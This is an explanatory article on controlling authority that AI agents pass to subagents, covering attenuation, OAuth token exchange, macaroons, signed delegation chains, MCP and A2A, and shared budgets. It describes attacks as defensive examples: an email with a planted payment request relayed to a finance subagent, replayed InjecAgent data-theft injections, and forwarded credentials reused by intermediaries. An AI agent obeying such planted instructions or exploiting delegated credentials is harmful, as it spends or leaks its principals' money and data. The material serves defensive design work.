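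The purchasing agent keeps its full rights throughout, so attenuation limits the damage from a faulty or compromised child but not from a faulty parent.

### Harmless rights that combine

An agent that may read confidential files and may send email outside the company can send the files out without exceeding either right. Splitting the two rights between children helps only if the children can't pass each other information. For example, the buyer can read Supplier A's prices and the negotiator can email Supplier B. If the buyer mentions the price in its report to the purchasing agent, and the purchasing agent repeats it to the negotiator, the negotiator could leak it to Supplier B. Miller and colleagues' test for a connecting path would reveal this path through the parent.

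Muruaga's remedy is to list forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside. A checkpoint records the kinds of action that agents take during a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can cause a prohibited outcome if three conditions hold. For each prohibited outcome, the list must include at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. The list must also stay the same during the session, and the checkpoint must consider actions one at a time. The last condition matters in a spawn tree because two children could otherwise each take one of the actions in a forbidden pair at the same moment.

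Even a small gap in the list can let many attacks through. Muruaga replayed 544 data-theft attacks from InjecAgent, a set of test cases for agents, assuming the model had already fallen for each one. None succeeded with the full list, but 39.9% did when one pair was missing. The perfect score is less impressive because the list contained the exact combinations the attacks used. In another test, Muruaga needed rules about sequences longer than pairs to stop some attacks, such as one where an agent could read a secret, write it into an intermediate document and send that document to someone inside the company. An attack spread over two sessions still got through because the checkpoint starts each session with an empty record.

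For the manufacturer, this remedy would also block honest work, because once the buyer had read A's prices, a rule for the whole tree would stop the negotiator from emailing anyone outside. Muruaga lets whoever creates the session exempt a pair in advance, but that would remove the protection where the manufacturer needs it. Wei and Xiong instead attach labels to data. Anything derived from A's prices carries their label, and the checkpoint releases it only to A. This is more precise in principle, but once a model has read the prices, anything it writes later could depend on them, so a careful system would have to label all its later output. It is simpler to keep the prices away from the negotiator from the start.

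### Tasks with no fixed scope

The table above depends on knowing what each child will need. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority. The agent may discover which file or tool it needs only after seeing intermediate results. For example, the price researcher might find a cheaper part with a different connector and need engineering drawings, which nobody would have put on its list, to check whether the part fits.

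Narrow grants can stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. Muruaga added the full set of checks to an agent and ran it on 949 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack. When the system refused every action that needed approval, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points. With simulated human approvals, it fell by 8.6 points overall, but the size of the drop varied widely. Approvals eliminated the drop in the travel tasks, while completion in the banking tasks still fell from 68.8% to 58.8%.

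A grant doesn't have to be final. In an object-capability system, a parent can send its child another reference whenever the child asks for one. If the parent lacks the right too, the request can go up to a person, and Zhou and Zhang define approvals to include those that expand a grant. But frequent requests would again lead people to click through prompts without reading them. Wei and Xiong therefore want the agent to look first for a plan that fits its existing grant. For example, an agent could analyse confidential records on the company's own machines or send them to an outside service. A grant that exactly fits the second plan is still broader than the task requires, because the task can be done without sending the records out.

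Another reply is to grant rights more freely for actions that can be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues for stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. Wei and Xiong would likewise let agents hold standing rights to read and to make reversible changes, but require fresh human approval for payments and disclosures. Their classification treats reading as trivially reversible. Reading does leave the database unchanged, but an agent that has read a price retains it and could disclose it. Broad reading rights are therefore a reasonable default for a child that can't send anything outside, but a poor one for the negotiator. The researcher could have the engineering drawings if it had no web access while using them.

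### A child that needs more than its parent

Strict attenuation has a drawback. Because no child may have a right its parent lacks, the first agent must hold every right that any descendant will need, even if each child holds only a few. Suppose the manufacturer wants only the buyer to be able to pay invoices. Under either definition of attenuation, the manufacturer would have to let the purchasing agent pay them too.

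There are good reasons for a child to have a right that its parent lacks. Hardy's compiler, for example, needed write access to the statistics file, which the users who ran it did not need. Companies similarly separate duties so that the employee who chooses a supplier can't also pay it.

The best reply is to have a trusted issuer grant the extra right directly to the child. In Wei and Xiong's design, a grant service issues grants according to the task, the organisation's policy and the user's own rights. A custodian keeps the actual credentials and either carries out approved calls or issues a credential limited to one call. The manufacturer could have the grant service give the buyer a right to pay without involving the purchasing agent. The theorem still applies, but to a separate chain that starts with the manufacturer's grant to the buyer. The purchasing agent can't pass the payment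 right to the negotiator because the purchasing agent never had that right. OpenClaw's exception for a front-desk agent that hands work to a more powerful coding agent is a simple version of this arrangement, with the operator's configuration file as the issuer.

The issuer has to follow the manufacturer's policy when deciding which rights to grant. If it grants whatever a parent requests for its children, the parent effectively holds all those rights itself. The issuer also becomes an attractive target, since an attacker who controls it can authorise anything.

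Even with a sound issuer, the purchasing agent still writes the buyer's instructions, so the buyer would get its right to pay from the issuer and the payee's name from the purchasing agent. The same split caused Tymshare to lose its billing records. The payment right should therefore specify what it covers, such as the invoice for one approved order, payable to the manufacturer's bank account on file. The purchasing agent could then tell the buyer when to pay, but couldn't change the amount or the recipient.

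## Delegation tokens and protocols: proving who authorised a subagent

Wei and Xiong's proof assumes that whoever checks an action can verify the grant behind it. This is fairly easy inside one harness, because the harness started the child and can tell which agent is making each call. It is harder for a remote service. When the buyer calls the order database, the database server receives an operation, some arguments and a credential, but not the conversation in which the purchasing agent created the buyer, or the earlier one in which an employee, Dana, asked for 500 parts. Any trustworthy information about either conversation has to come with the credential.

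### Three ways for a child to identify itself

In the simplest arrangement, the buyer uses the purchasing agent's key. The server can't tell the two apart, so it applies the purchasing agent's limits to the buyer, and the manufacturer can block the buyer only by blocking every agent that uses the key.

The manufacturer could instead give the buyer its own account. The server can then limit, log and block the buyer separately, but the account has no connection to Dana. Suppose the manufacturer has three factories and Dana may change orders only for hers. A buyer account that serves all three needs access to all their orders, so a buyer working for Dana could change an order that Dana may not, which would make it a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler.

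In the third arrangement, the buyer presents a token that records the delegation chain from Dana to the purchasing agent to the buyer. The server can apply Dana's limits as well as the buyer's, and an auditor can trace the order back to her. This takes more work, because somebody has to issue the tokens and every service has to be able to read them.

The first two arrangements are prone to what *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the transitive delegation problem. A parent agent summarises the user's task, and a subagent receives part of the summary. The subagent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user, so the call is authenticated but can no longer be traced to what the user authorised.

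In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a planted request for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the job was read-only, and the subagent pays with a valid credential. The payment service can verify the caller's identity but can't detect that the user never authorised a payment.

### Token exchange, field by field

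OAuth is the framework behind the web pages where you choose whether to let an app read your calendar. If you agree, an authorisation server issues an access token, which the app sends with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines an extension that lets a program trade one token for another.

Suppose the purchasing agent already holds a token for acting on Dana's behalf. To get one for the buyer, the harness sends the company's authorisation server a request with these fields:

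| Field | Mandatory? | Meaning | Value for the buyer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| `grant_type` | Yes | Marks the request as a token exchange | A fixed value |
| `subject_token` | Yes | Identifies the party on whose behalf the request is made | The purchasing agent's token for Dana |
| `subject_token_type` | Yes | The kind of subject token | Access token |
| `actor_token` | No | Identifies the party that will act | The buyer's own identity token |
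| `actor_token_type` | Only with an actor token | The kind of actor token | JWT, a common signed format |
| `resource` | No | The web address of the target service | The order database's address |
| `audience` | No | The target service's name | Omitted |
| `scope` | No | The rights the new token should carry | Read and update orders |
| `requested_token_type` | No | The kind of token wanted | Access token |

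The server checks both tokens and returns the new one in a field called `access_token`. Another field gives the token's kind, and `token_type` tells the client how to use it. If `token_type` is "Bearer", anyone who holds the token can use it without further proof. The server should also give the token's lifetime, and it must list the granted scope if that differs from the requested one. It can include a refresh token to get new tokens later, but usually doesn't.

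Decoded, the buyer's token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.manufacturer.example",
  "exp": 1796472600,
  "sub": "dana@manufacturer.example",
  "scope": "orders.read orders.update",
  "act": {
    "sub": "buyer",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three lines give the issuer, the service that should accept the token and the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. The subject, `sub`, is Dana, because the buyer acts for her. The outer `act` names the current actor, and the `act` inside it names the previous one. A longer chain adds more layers, with the earliest agent in the innermost.

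If the harness leaves out the actor token, the new token names only Dana, and the order database cannot distinguish the order from one she placed herself. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. An agent system can therefore use token exchange correctly and still hide every agent involved.

### What the standard leaves to the authorisation server

When a service decides whether to allow a request, the standard requires it to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. The earlier actors nested in the token are "informational only", so the service may not reject a request because the chain looks suspicious. The order database may refuse the request because of Dana or the buyer, but not because the purchasing agent passed the work on. This rule means services don't need a policy for every possible chain, but it also means the history is mainly useful to auditors.

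Any check on who may delegate to whom therefore has to happen when the authorisation server issues the token. A token can include a `may_act` claim, which names a party that may act for the subject. Dana's token could name the purchasing agent, but it's harder to name a buyer that the purchasing agent will create an hour later. *A2A Trust* (2026), a draft posted to the IETF in August, makes a similar objection to tokens of this type: agents start dynamically and don't last long, and no registry lists the templates they come from.

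The token exchange standard does not require each new token's rights to be a subset of the earlier grant's, although the same draft states that it does. Jones and colleagues mention a narrower token as one possible result and suggest limiting scope to reduce abuse. But they leave the policy to whoever runs the authorisation server, so a company that wants attenuation has to configure it.

The standard also has no rule for when the same actor appears twice. If a fork uses its parent's name, the chain could contain one purchasing agent entry nested inside another, and an auditor couldn't tell whether a copy had acted or the original had exchanged its token twice. Giving each fork its own name would avoid this.

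Several drafts submitted to the IETF try to fill these gaps:

- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six ways to preserve and check the chain. Some disclose all the actors and others only some, which would suit a manufacturer that doesn't want suppliers to see its internal agents.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common structure for the `act` claim across several types of token.
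- Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, puts a chain of grants in a header of the web request. Each link must narrow the scope and may not extend the expiry time, and the receiving service checks every link instead of only the last.
- Trujillo (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance*, uses certificates to let a service validate the chain of agents that started one another.

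These are proposals, not standards, and some will probably lapse. *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Profile for OAuth Transaction Tokens* (Liu and Ni, 2025) proposed a way to record chains of agent calls within a trusted domain, and that version expired in April 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. According to Wei and Xiong, its cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents.

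### Macaroons: restricting a token without asking anyone

With token exchange, the authorisation server has to issue a new token for every child. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) describe a token that its holder can restrict without contacting any server. They call each restriction a caveat.

The construction uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Only someone with the key can feasibly compute the string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the key.

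Suppose the order database has a secret key K. It chooses an identifier, id, and computes a signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

The purchasing agent receives id and s₀, which together are a macaroon with no caveats. Before passing it to the buyer, the purchasing agent adds the caveat c₁, "order = 812", and uses the old signature as the key for the new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The buyer receives id, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀. It can add a caveat of its own, such as c₂, "time before 14:05", so that a stolen copy soon becomes useless:

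s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

In general, sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ). When the buyer presents the macaroon, the database recomputes the sequence from K and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

A thief who steals the final macaroon has id, c₁, c₂ and s₂. To use it after 14:05, the thief would have to remove c₂ and present s₁. The thief can't compute s₁ from s₂, because s₁ was the HMAC key that produced s₂ and an HMAC's output doesn't reveal its key. The buyer likewise can't remove c₁, because it would need s₀. Any holder can add a caveat using the current signature, but can't remove an existing one without an earlier signature that it never received.

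A holder also cannot widen a macaroon's permissions by adding a more generous caveat, because every caveat must be satisfied. If the buyer adds "order = 900" to a macaroon that already contains "order = 812", the resulting macaroon permits nothing.

The guarantee fails if the child also gets the unrestricted macaroon. If s₀ appears in the purchasing agent's conversation, a fork copies it and can ignore the restricted version. The harness should therefore store macaroons outside the model's context, as it should other credentials.

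### Requiring approval from a third party

A caveat can also require proof from another service. Suppose the buyer may place the order only after a manager approves it. The purchasing agent can set this up as follows:

1. It generates a new key and sends it to the company's approval service with the condition "a manager approved order 812". The service returns an identifier that encodes both in a form only it can read.
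2. The purchasing agent adds a caveat containing this identifier and a copy of the new key, encrypted with the macaroon's current signature. The database can decrypt the copy because it can recompute every signature from K.
3. The buyer sends the identifier to the approval service. If the manager has approved, the service returns a second macaroon whose first signature uses the new key.
4. The buyer cryptographically ties the second macaroon to the first and sends both to the database.

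If a dishonest service receives the proof of approval, the last step stops it from reusing that proof with a different macaroon. The database never has to contact the approval service. The second macaroon can expire after minutes or seconds, so that the approval is recent.

Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the secret key K, and anyone with K could forge or change the macaroon. This is a major limitation when agents work across companies, since Supplier A couldn't check a macaroon issued by the manufacturer. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this problem.

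An ordinary macaroon also doesn't prove who added each caveat, so it is better at limiting a subagent's authority than at recording who delegated it. The database can verify that the buyer's authority came from a macaroon it issued, but not that the purchasing agent narrowed it.

Few organisations seem to use macaroons. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a post by the hosting company Fly.io, calls them "more talked about than implemented", although its sample code for verifying one is only about ten lines long. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard among the reasons to avoid them.

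### Signed chains and child certificates

Digital signatures let outsiders verify a chain of delegation. The signer creates a signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but can't create one. If each parent signs the grant to its child, Supplier A can check every link without holding a secret that would let it forge one.

*AIP* (2026) combines an agent's identity, its narrowed rights and the history of the delegation in one such token. Each link adds 340 to 380 bytes. In a test with several agents running on the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. It added 0.22 milliseconds to calls to a tool server. The protocol also rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Only the chained token caught overlong chains and attempts to evade the audit record. The paper compared the protocol only with plain signed tokens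 and no authentication, so its overhead relative to a full OAuth system is still unknown.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes stricter verification. The verifier starts with the last agent and works back to the first grant. At each link, it checks the signature, whether the child's rights are narrower than the parent's, and whether anybody has withdrawn the grant. It never relies on an earlier check of the chain. A separate rule specifies which types of agent may delegate to which, so the manufacturer could let a purchasing agent start a buyer but prevent buyers from starting other agents.

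Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, give every agent a certificate that states its identity and its maximum rights. Trusted software called the kernel holds the agent's private key, so the model never has access to it. To create a child:

1. The parent asks the kernel for a child certificate and lists the rights the child should have.
2. The kernel traces the parent's certificates back to a central registry. It then checks that the child's rights are a subset of the parent's and that the chain isn't too long.
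3. The kernel generates a new pair of keys for the child.
4. The registry issues the certificate, signed with the parent's key. It can't outlast the parent's certificate, and the child must belong to the same organisation.

Each child gets its own keys but remains linked to its parent, which avoids the problems of a shared credential. Withdrawing the parent's certificate also invalidates its descendants' certificates. But Zou and colleagues give no performance measurements for the design, and their security argument assumes that the registry is honest and that nobody has compromised the kernel.

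Their rule for cooperation between two existing agents, A and B, may also be too strict. A session between them gets the rights

S_session = S_policy ∩ (S_A ∩ S_B),

where S_A and S_B are the two agents' maximum rights and S_policy is what the receiving agent's own policy allows. The price researcher therefore can't use the buyer to overwrite a record that the researcher may not touch. But the same formula seems to rule out legitimate requests to a more powerful agent, such as OpenClaw's front-desk agent handing work to a coding agent. The formula would need an exception for cases that the operator has approved.

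### What MCP and A2A specify

Two protocols carry much of the traffic between agents and other systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tool servers, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent give tasks to another, including one from a different company. Neither fully specifies how authority passes down a chain of agents.

According to Wei and Xiong, MCP's July 2026 specification treats a tool server as an OAuth resource server, which accepts OAuth access tokens. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, note that the version of OAuth that MCP requires improves token protection but doesn't change delegation or scopes. Zou and colleagues add that core MCP doesn't define an identity for agents. A tool server can therefore check that the buyer's token is valid, but MCP doesn't require the token to name Dana or the purchasing agent.

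In A2A, an agent describes itself and its skills in a signed "agent card". Wei and Xiong point out that the card establishes who an agent claims to be but doesn't limit the authority that another agent passes to it. They cite cA2A, a proposed addition to A2A, as an attempt to fix this with credentials that narrow at each step and a record of each delegation.

Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, lets an agent pause mid-task to ask for authorisation, and the request travels along the delegation chain. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) treats this as a step towards granting authority for a task rather than to an agent. It would help when nobody can predict what the work will require, such as when the price researcher suddenly needs engineering drawings.

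The credentials that agents pass along remain a weak point. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the A2A protocol, finds that the protocol loses track of the originating agent over several steps and doesn't stop an agent in the middle from keeping a forwarded credential and reusing it later. If the negotiator forwarded its credential to an outside translation agent, that agent could go on using it after the letter was finished. The paper's machine-checked model of the multi-step case suggests that the fault lies in the protocol and not just in careless implementations.

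The proposed remedy is to make a token work only at a named service and only for a sender that can prove it holds a particular private key. The translation agent could not then use the negotiator's token and would have to request its own, so an authorisation server could check the delegation. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, combines token exchange with proof that the sender holds the key.

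A more complete check on A2A has shown encouraging but limited early results. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tested a prototype that checks inherited authority separately from the current caller's identity. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks in a simulated four-party workflow. However, the chain had a fixed length, whereas a purchasing agent may decide while it works how many children to start.

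### A valid chain doesn't prove that the user asked

Even a perfect record of the chain solves only part of the transitive delegation problem. The sample token above proves that the buyer may update orders for Dana, but it is just as valid if the buyer orders 5,000 parts when Dana wanted 500. The token records who delegated to whom, but its scope, "update orders", doesn't specify what Dana wanted to order.

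South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, address this gap by translating a user's plain-language permissions into access rules that a person can review. They also want delegation to agents to be authenticated, authorised and auditable. Dana's request could become a rule allowing one order to Supplier A for 500 parts, which she could correct before the purchasing agent started work. An existing OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token carry such details about a single transaction.

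The translation is then the weak point. Surapani and colleagues warn that it can be unclear how to divide a request into tasks, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for broader rights than the user intended. The rule should therefore come from Dana's own words, before the agent reads supplier emails or web pages. She is also more likely to notice a mistake in a short rule about quantity, supplier and price than in a long list of technical permissions.

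### Offline tokens or a central check

Issuing a signed token fixes the terms of a delegation. Ibrahim and Li argue that this suits agents poorly, because circumstances change and agents come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. They prefer to store delegations on a central server and evaluate them at every request.

Their design builds on relationship-based access control, in which the server stores facts such as "Dana is an editor of order 812" and derives permissions from them. For a user u, a relation ℓ and an object o, the basic test is

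Check(u, ℓ, o) is true exactly when u ∈ Users(o, ℓ),

where Users(o, ℓ) is the set of users who have that relation to the object. Ibrahim and Li add delegation and scope as further relations, without rewriting the company's existing rules. The buyer could then update order 812 only if Dana may update it, current delegations connect her to the buyer, and the order falls within their scope. A delegation can also carry conditions, such as a ten-second limit or a requirement for secure hardware, and the server evaluates them at each check. If Dana moves to another factory and loses access to the order, the buyer's next request fails.

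A central server can also keep the record that child agents need when they share a limit. If two of them each hold a valid token for the same purchase, neither token shows whether the other agent has already bought the parts.

Reliability is a better argument for giving agents offline tokens than speed, because agents that depend on a central server stop working when it fails. The server is also a target for attackers, but so is the key that signs the first grant in a chain. Speed is the usual argument, but it's weak for agents because the models themselves are slow. In the *AIP* test with several agents, the whole process took about 2.7 seconds, so even a 50-millisecond call to a central server would have added less than 2%.

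Offline tokens are most useful between companies. Supplier A may have no access to the manufacturer's permission server, and the manufacturer may not want to open it to every supplier. A can check a signed chain with only a public key it trusts and a format it understands. But A still has to decide whose signatures to accept, and it may not learn promptly that the manufacturer has withdrawn a grant.

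Surapani and colleagues suggest using narrow tokens for low-risk reading, a check at the server for medium-risk actions, and fresh human approval for the riskiest ones. A single macaroon token can support both methods. The buyer could read order 812 with the token alone, but a caveat on updates would require recent proof from the manufacturer's approval service. If that service were down, the buyer could still look up the order but couldn't change it.

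## Budgets: dividing money and computing among children

A signed token can prove that an agent may spend up to $10,000, but it can't show how much of the money is left. In *AIP*, for example, a token can carry a dollar limit that never rises as agents delegate. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that this limit applies to a single token and is not a running balance, so other software has to add up what all the agents spend.

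### How a copied limit multiplies

With three layers of children, copying the purchasing agent's $10,000 limit turned it into $400,000. In general, if every agent starts b children and the tree has d layers below the first agent, the number of agents is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)

when b is greater than 1. If each agent has its own copy of a limit L, together they can spend N × L. With b = 3 and d = 3, N is (81 − 1) / 2 = 40. With five children per agent instead of three, N is 156 and the limit allows $1.56 million. Most of the agents are in the bottom layer, which has 27 of the 40 in the first example, so removing that layer cuts the possible spending from $400,000 to $130,000.

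Unix has had a version of this problem for decades. On Linux, a forked process inherits its parent's limit on processor time, but its count of time used starts at zero, so a program with a limit of 60 seconds can get more time by forking. Copies of an agent can get around a per-person quota in the same way if a service counts each copy as a new person.

### Splitting the budget in advance

*Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, proves that agents can't protect a shared budget if each one checks only its own spending, however careful those checks are. It suggests either dividing the budget into separate shares or checking the total in one ledger.

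Suppose the manufacturer needs two kinds of parts, and the purchasing agent starts a buyer for each. It could split its $10,000 budget evenly, giving each buyer $5,000. The shares must add up to no more than the parent's budget, and the parent must give up what it hands out. If the parent gives its children $10,000 but can still spend its own $10,000, and the agents below it do the same, every layer of the tree can spend the full amount. With three layers below the first agent, total spending could reach $40,000.

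Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, uses the programming language Rust to enforce both the division and the handover of budgets. Khan's library represents a budget as an object that code can hand over but can't copy. A program won't compile if its code has a parent spend from a budget already given to a child.

When a child has two parents, the same money can be counted twice. For example, both buyers might send their work to one reviewer, each with a reference to the same $1,000 for checking it. Zhu and Wang warn that the reviewer must not end up with $2,000, so the software has to track where each share came from instead of adding up whatever a child receives.

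The drawback of splitting is that one child can't use another's unspent money. A buyer with $5,000 can't place a $6,000 order even if the other buyer has spent nothing. The parent could move money from one buyer to the other, but only after confirming that the first hasn't spent it.

On the other hand, a child with its own share can keep working when it can't reach the rest of the tree. Zhu and Wang prove that a shared pool can't safely offer the same advantage, because when two groups of agents have lost contact, unassigned money can't stay available to both without the risk that both spend it. Splitting therefore suits agents at different companies, which may find a shared ledger impractical anyway.

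### How two buyers spend the same money

Agents within one company can usually share a ledger. If each buyer checks the balance before it pays, they seem to be safe, but they can still overspend when they act at almost the same time:

| Step | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Balance in the ledger |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | Reads the balance | | $10,000 |
| 2 | | Reads the balance | $10,000 |
| 3 | Pays $6,000 and records $4,000 left | | $4,000 |
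| 4 | | Pays $6,000 and records $4,000 left | $4,000 |

The buyers have spent $12,000, and the ledger shows that $4,000 remains. A third buyer could spend that as well.

Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which agent acts first. Khan reproduced it with several agents that shared one budget. Without protection, they overspent in all 30 runs. Three protected versions never overspent in 30 runs each. One was an ordinary Python counter with a lock, which lets only one agent use the counter at a time. A programmer can therefore prevent the race without the Rust library, but the library makes it impossible to forget the protection.

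The same race appears in 11 of the 63 confirmed budget overruns from 2023 to 2026 that Khan catalogued from public reports about 21 agent frameworks. The number 11 is approximate because two people who independently classified the incidents agreed only moderately about their causes. Khan searched specifically for overruns, so the catalogue shows that they recur in unrelated projects but not how common they are.

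### Reserving money before spending it

A lock works, but if a buyer holds it until a supplier confirms the payment, every other buyer has to wait. Reservations avoid this. Before a buyer contacts the supplier, it asks the ledger to set aside the most the purchase could cost.

Let B be the budget, S the amount spent and R the amount reserved. When an agent asks to reserve x, the ledger agrees only if

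S + R + x ≤ B,

and then adds x to R. When the actual charge y arrives, the ledger subtracts x from R and adds y to S. If y is less than x, the difference becomes available to everyone again.

The total S + R can't exceed B. The ledger's test ensures this for each new reservation, and settling a purchase changes the total by y − x, which can't raise it if the charge y is no larger than the reservation x.

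The test and the addition to R have to be atomic, meaning that no other agent's request can come between them. Otherwise, both buyers could still pass the test before the ledger recorded either reservation. Wei and Xiong note that two agents with permission to make one purchase each will make two in total. A main result of their paper is that atomic reservations preserve a shared limit even when agents act at the same time.

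In the manufacturer's case, the ledger should also reserve money that a child has promised to spend. When the purchasing agent agrees to pay Supplier A $4,000 for the 500 parts, the ledger should set that amount aside immediately. Otherwise, the other children could stay within every limit and still spend the money before the order goes out.

### When the price isn't known in advance

Reserving money is easy for parts with a fixed price but harder for a call to a language model, because the cost depends on how much the model writes.

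Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost of a call. The excess comes back when the call finishes, so the method mainly limits how many calls can run at once. For example, if each call costs $1 but reserves $5, a $100 budget allows 20 calls at a time instead of 100. Large reservations also tie up cash on a prepaid account. According to Khan, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents would set aside $3,000 to cover $500 of spending.

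More exact estimates take longer. When the provider's own software counted the tokens, reservations came close to the actual cost, but each call took about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds longer. Khan's adaptive method, which adds no delay, reserved about twice the actual cost in the median case.

None of these methods gives a firm limit for models that reason before they answer. Khan found that providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens, which the usual cap on output doesn't cover. The charge y can then exceed the reservation x, and the proof above no longer holds. This is a serious gap because most leading models now reason this way. Khan recommends using the provider's own limits on reasoning as the main control for these models.

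### When the reply gets lost

Suppose two buyers each have permission to make one payment. Buyer 2 makes its payment. Buyer 1 sends its payment, but the confirmation gets lost. After a while the harness marks buyer 1 as failed and returns its unused permission to the parent, which gives it to buyer 2. Buyer 2 pays again, and then buyer 1's payment goes through. The agents have made three payments with permission for two, although the budget was divided correctly at every step.

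Zhu and Wang use this example to argue that a timeout should never release a reservation. The money should stay reserved until the payment service proves that the payment succeeded or did not happen. If nobody can find out which, the ledger should write the amount off. Every attempt at the same payment should carry the same identifier, so that the service can recognise a retry and charge only once.

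This rule can lock up money for a long time, and an unreliable supplier could leave much of the $10,000 unusable. For payments, that is usually better than paying twice. A company could reasonably apply the rule less strictly to small computing charges, where an occasional double charge costs less than stopping the work.

Zhu and Wang prove that their design keeps spending within the budget despite crashes, repeated messages and lost connections. The proof assumes every payment goes through a gateway that enforces the rules. They tested the design with model checking, which searches a simplified version of the system for failures, and with two real processes that they deliberately crashed. They didn't test it in a working business.

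### Wallets and payment mandates

For purchases, the manufacturer can let a payment company keep the ledger. Khan mentions ATXP, which rejects a request when the agent's wallet is empty. If both buyers draw on one wallet with $10,000 in it, the provider can stop them from overspending even if the manufacturer's software has a race condition.

A payment mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may buy. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a user can sign a mandate for an exact basket of goods. The user can also sign one that sets conditions, such as a maximum price, for a purchase the agent will make later by itself.

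Like any signed token, a mandate doesn't show whether another child has already used it, so somebody has to record the first use and refuse the second. The payment provider is best placed to do this, because two sellers wouldn't know about each other's sales.

### Token budgets

The manufacturer could give all its purchasing money to a single buyer, but it has to divide computing because every child uses tokens.

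Children also make a task more expensive. At the costs Lyu and colleagues measured for coding teams, a budget based on one agent working alone would run out when the team was roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the task.

Codex has had an optional token budget since June 2026. The Codex developer rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)* describes it as shared by all the agents in one run. Users can make the tokens a model reads count for less than the tokens it writes. With the weights in the developer's example, 50,000 newly read tokens and 10,000 written tokens use 15,000 tokens of the budget. The count leaves out input that the provider has already cached, which should favour forks, since they can reuse their parent's cached conversation.

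According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets*, Codex deducts tokens only after each response is complete, without reserving any beforehand. If six agents are each writing a response of 20,000 tokens when the budget is almost gone, they can overshoot it by nearly 120,000. That overshoot has a limit and may be acceptable for computing, but a company couldn't pay suppliers this way, because six payments already on their way might each be for thousands of dollars.

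Copying a whole Codex session may also copy its budget. In *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (June 2026), Vaughan wrote that each session a user creates with `codex fork` gets its own counter. Some details in that post don't match the developer's description, so users may want to test this in their own version before relying on it.

Tests by rka-oai (2026) confirm that Codex stops the current turn and refuses later ones when the shared budget runs out. The parent may therefore have no tokens left to collect its children's finished work.

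On Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs called contracts, the sender of a transaction sets one limit on gas, a unit of computing work, for everything the transaction causes. When one contract calls another, it can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas, and it gets back any that the called contract doesn't use. The gas it keeps lets it respond if the called contract runs out. Ethereum can enforce the shared limit without reservations because the contracts in a transaction run one at a time, whereas subagents often run in parallel. An agent harness could similarly keep back enough tokens for the parent to write a final report, though a 64th would probably be too little.

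### The six-part budget in *Bounded Agents*

Tokens and dollars don't measure all the harm that agents can do. Muruaga therefore gives each session a budget with six limits:

| Symbol | What it limits |
| :- | :- |
| δmax | The number of delegation steps |
| βmax | The total "blast radius", a score for possible damage |
| ρmax | Irreversible effects |
| σmax | The sensitivity of the data |
| κ | Combinations of actions across different domains |
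| costmax | The cost of computing |

Software outside the model sets these limits at the start, and they can only stay the same or fall as agents delegate.

For the blast radius, each resource has a score between 0 and 1. The default score is 0.4 times how many people or systems an action could affect, plus 0.4 times how hard it would be to reverse, plus 0.2 times how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and an external email 0.78. If the limit is 2 and the agents have used 1.3, an agent could still edit the team document but couldn't send the email.

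A child starts with its parent's use already counted. In this example, it would start at 1.3 and have at most 0.7 left. This prevents an agent from resetting the count by starting a child, which a Unix process can do with processor time. Muruaga proves that a child can never reach more than its parent.

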